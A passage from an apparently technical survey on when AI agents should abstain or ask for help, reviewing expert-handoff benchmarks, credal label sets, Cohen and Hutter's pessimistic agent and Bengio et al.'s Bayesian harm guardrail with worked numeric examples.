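Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, extended the test to 19 environments, including mazes, video games and a simulated robot arm. They penalized the agent for each step that the expert controlled and compared 23 methods. No method did best in more than three environments, and asking for help at random, with a frequency chosen in a simulated trial, was among the strongest. Scores based on the agent's confidence did clearly better than a detector of unusual inputs in 10 of the 19 environments. When Danesh and colleagues trained helpers with access to the test conditions, letting them see the raw observations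 improved results in 15 environments. None of the comparisons included an ensemble, so the studies do not show how disagreement among an ensemble's members would have ranked.

A learned rule may work better than any fixed score. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a trained policy for requesting help beat rules based on thresholds and scores in simulations of a robot exploring an area. But people don't always agree on the right action. For *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators judged whether an AI agent should act, ask, request something or refuse in each of 156 situations. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether it should act at all in 74% to 80% of the situations, which limits how well any uncertainty score can match human judgement.

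### Guarantees that assume the truth is included

A system can also abstain partly by returning several labels instead of one. Javanmardi and colleagues build such label sets from credal sets. Suppose the credal set for an input gives A a probability between 0.6 and 0.7, B between 0.3 and 0.4, and C between 0 and 0.1. Since C has a probability of at most 0.1, the set {A, B} contains the correct label for this input at least 90% of the time, provided that the credal set contains the true distribution. When the researchers cannot assume this, they adjust the size of the label sets using held-out inputs with known label distributions.

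In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter describe an idealised agent with a prior over many models of the world. At each step it lists the models from most to least probable until they account for a share $\beta$ of the posterior, then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also hand control to a mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will, with high probability, not cause kinds of events that have never happened before. Its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and it asks for help less and less often.

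The proof depends on the true model staying on the list. If that model has prior weight $w$, the chance that its posterior weight ever falls to $\delta w$ or below is at most $\delta$, however long the agent runs. With a prior weight of 1% and $\delta = 0.05$, there is at least a 95% chance that the true model always keeps more than 0.05% of the posterior, in which case an agent with $\beta = 0.9995$ always has it on the list.

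*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a guardrail that blocks an action if it could be harmful under some plausible hypothesis. When observations are independent, the guardrail uses the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior probability and probability of harm. Suppose three hypotheses have posterior probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05, and their probabilities of harm are 0.001, 0.02 and 0.9. The products are 0.0007, 0.005 and 0.045, so the guardrail uses the third hypothesis's estimate of 0.9, although the average weighted by posterior probability is about 0.05.

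Once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior probability, the chosen hypothesis cannot understate the harm. Its posterior probability multiplied by its estimate of harm is at least as large as the same product for the true hypothesis. Since its posterior probability is no larger, its estimate of harm must be at least as high. This requires data that eventually favour the true hypothesis, which Young's hidden bit rules out. A second result does not require independent observations and takes the worst case over a set of sufficiently probable hypotheses.

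Such a set makes an agent appropriately cautious about the drug that was never tested in children. The model in which the drug never works in children keeps half of the posterior probability no matter how many adults recover, so an agent that guards against the worst model in the set will not rely on the drug for a child.

Both proposals require a posterior that nobody can compute for large models, and a deep ensemble is not a substitute for it. The designer also has to include the true model and give it enough prior weight. A class broad enough to make including it likely gives most models very little prior weight. If the true model has a weight of one in a billion, the same 95% guarantee requires the agent to take into account every model with a posterior weight above one in 20 billion, and some of those will predict disaster from almost any action. If the class omits the true model, the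 posterior concentrates on the included models that best predict the data so far, and all of them may predict that a harmful action is safe.
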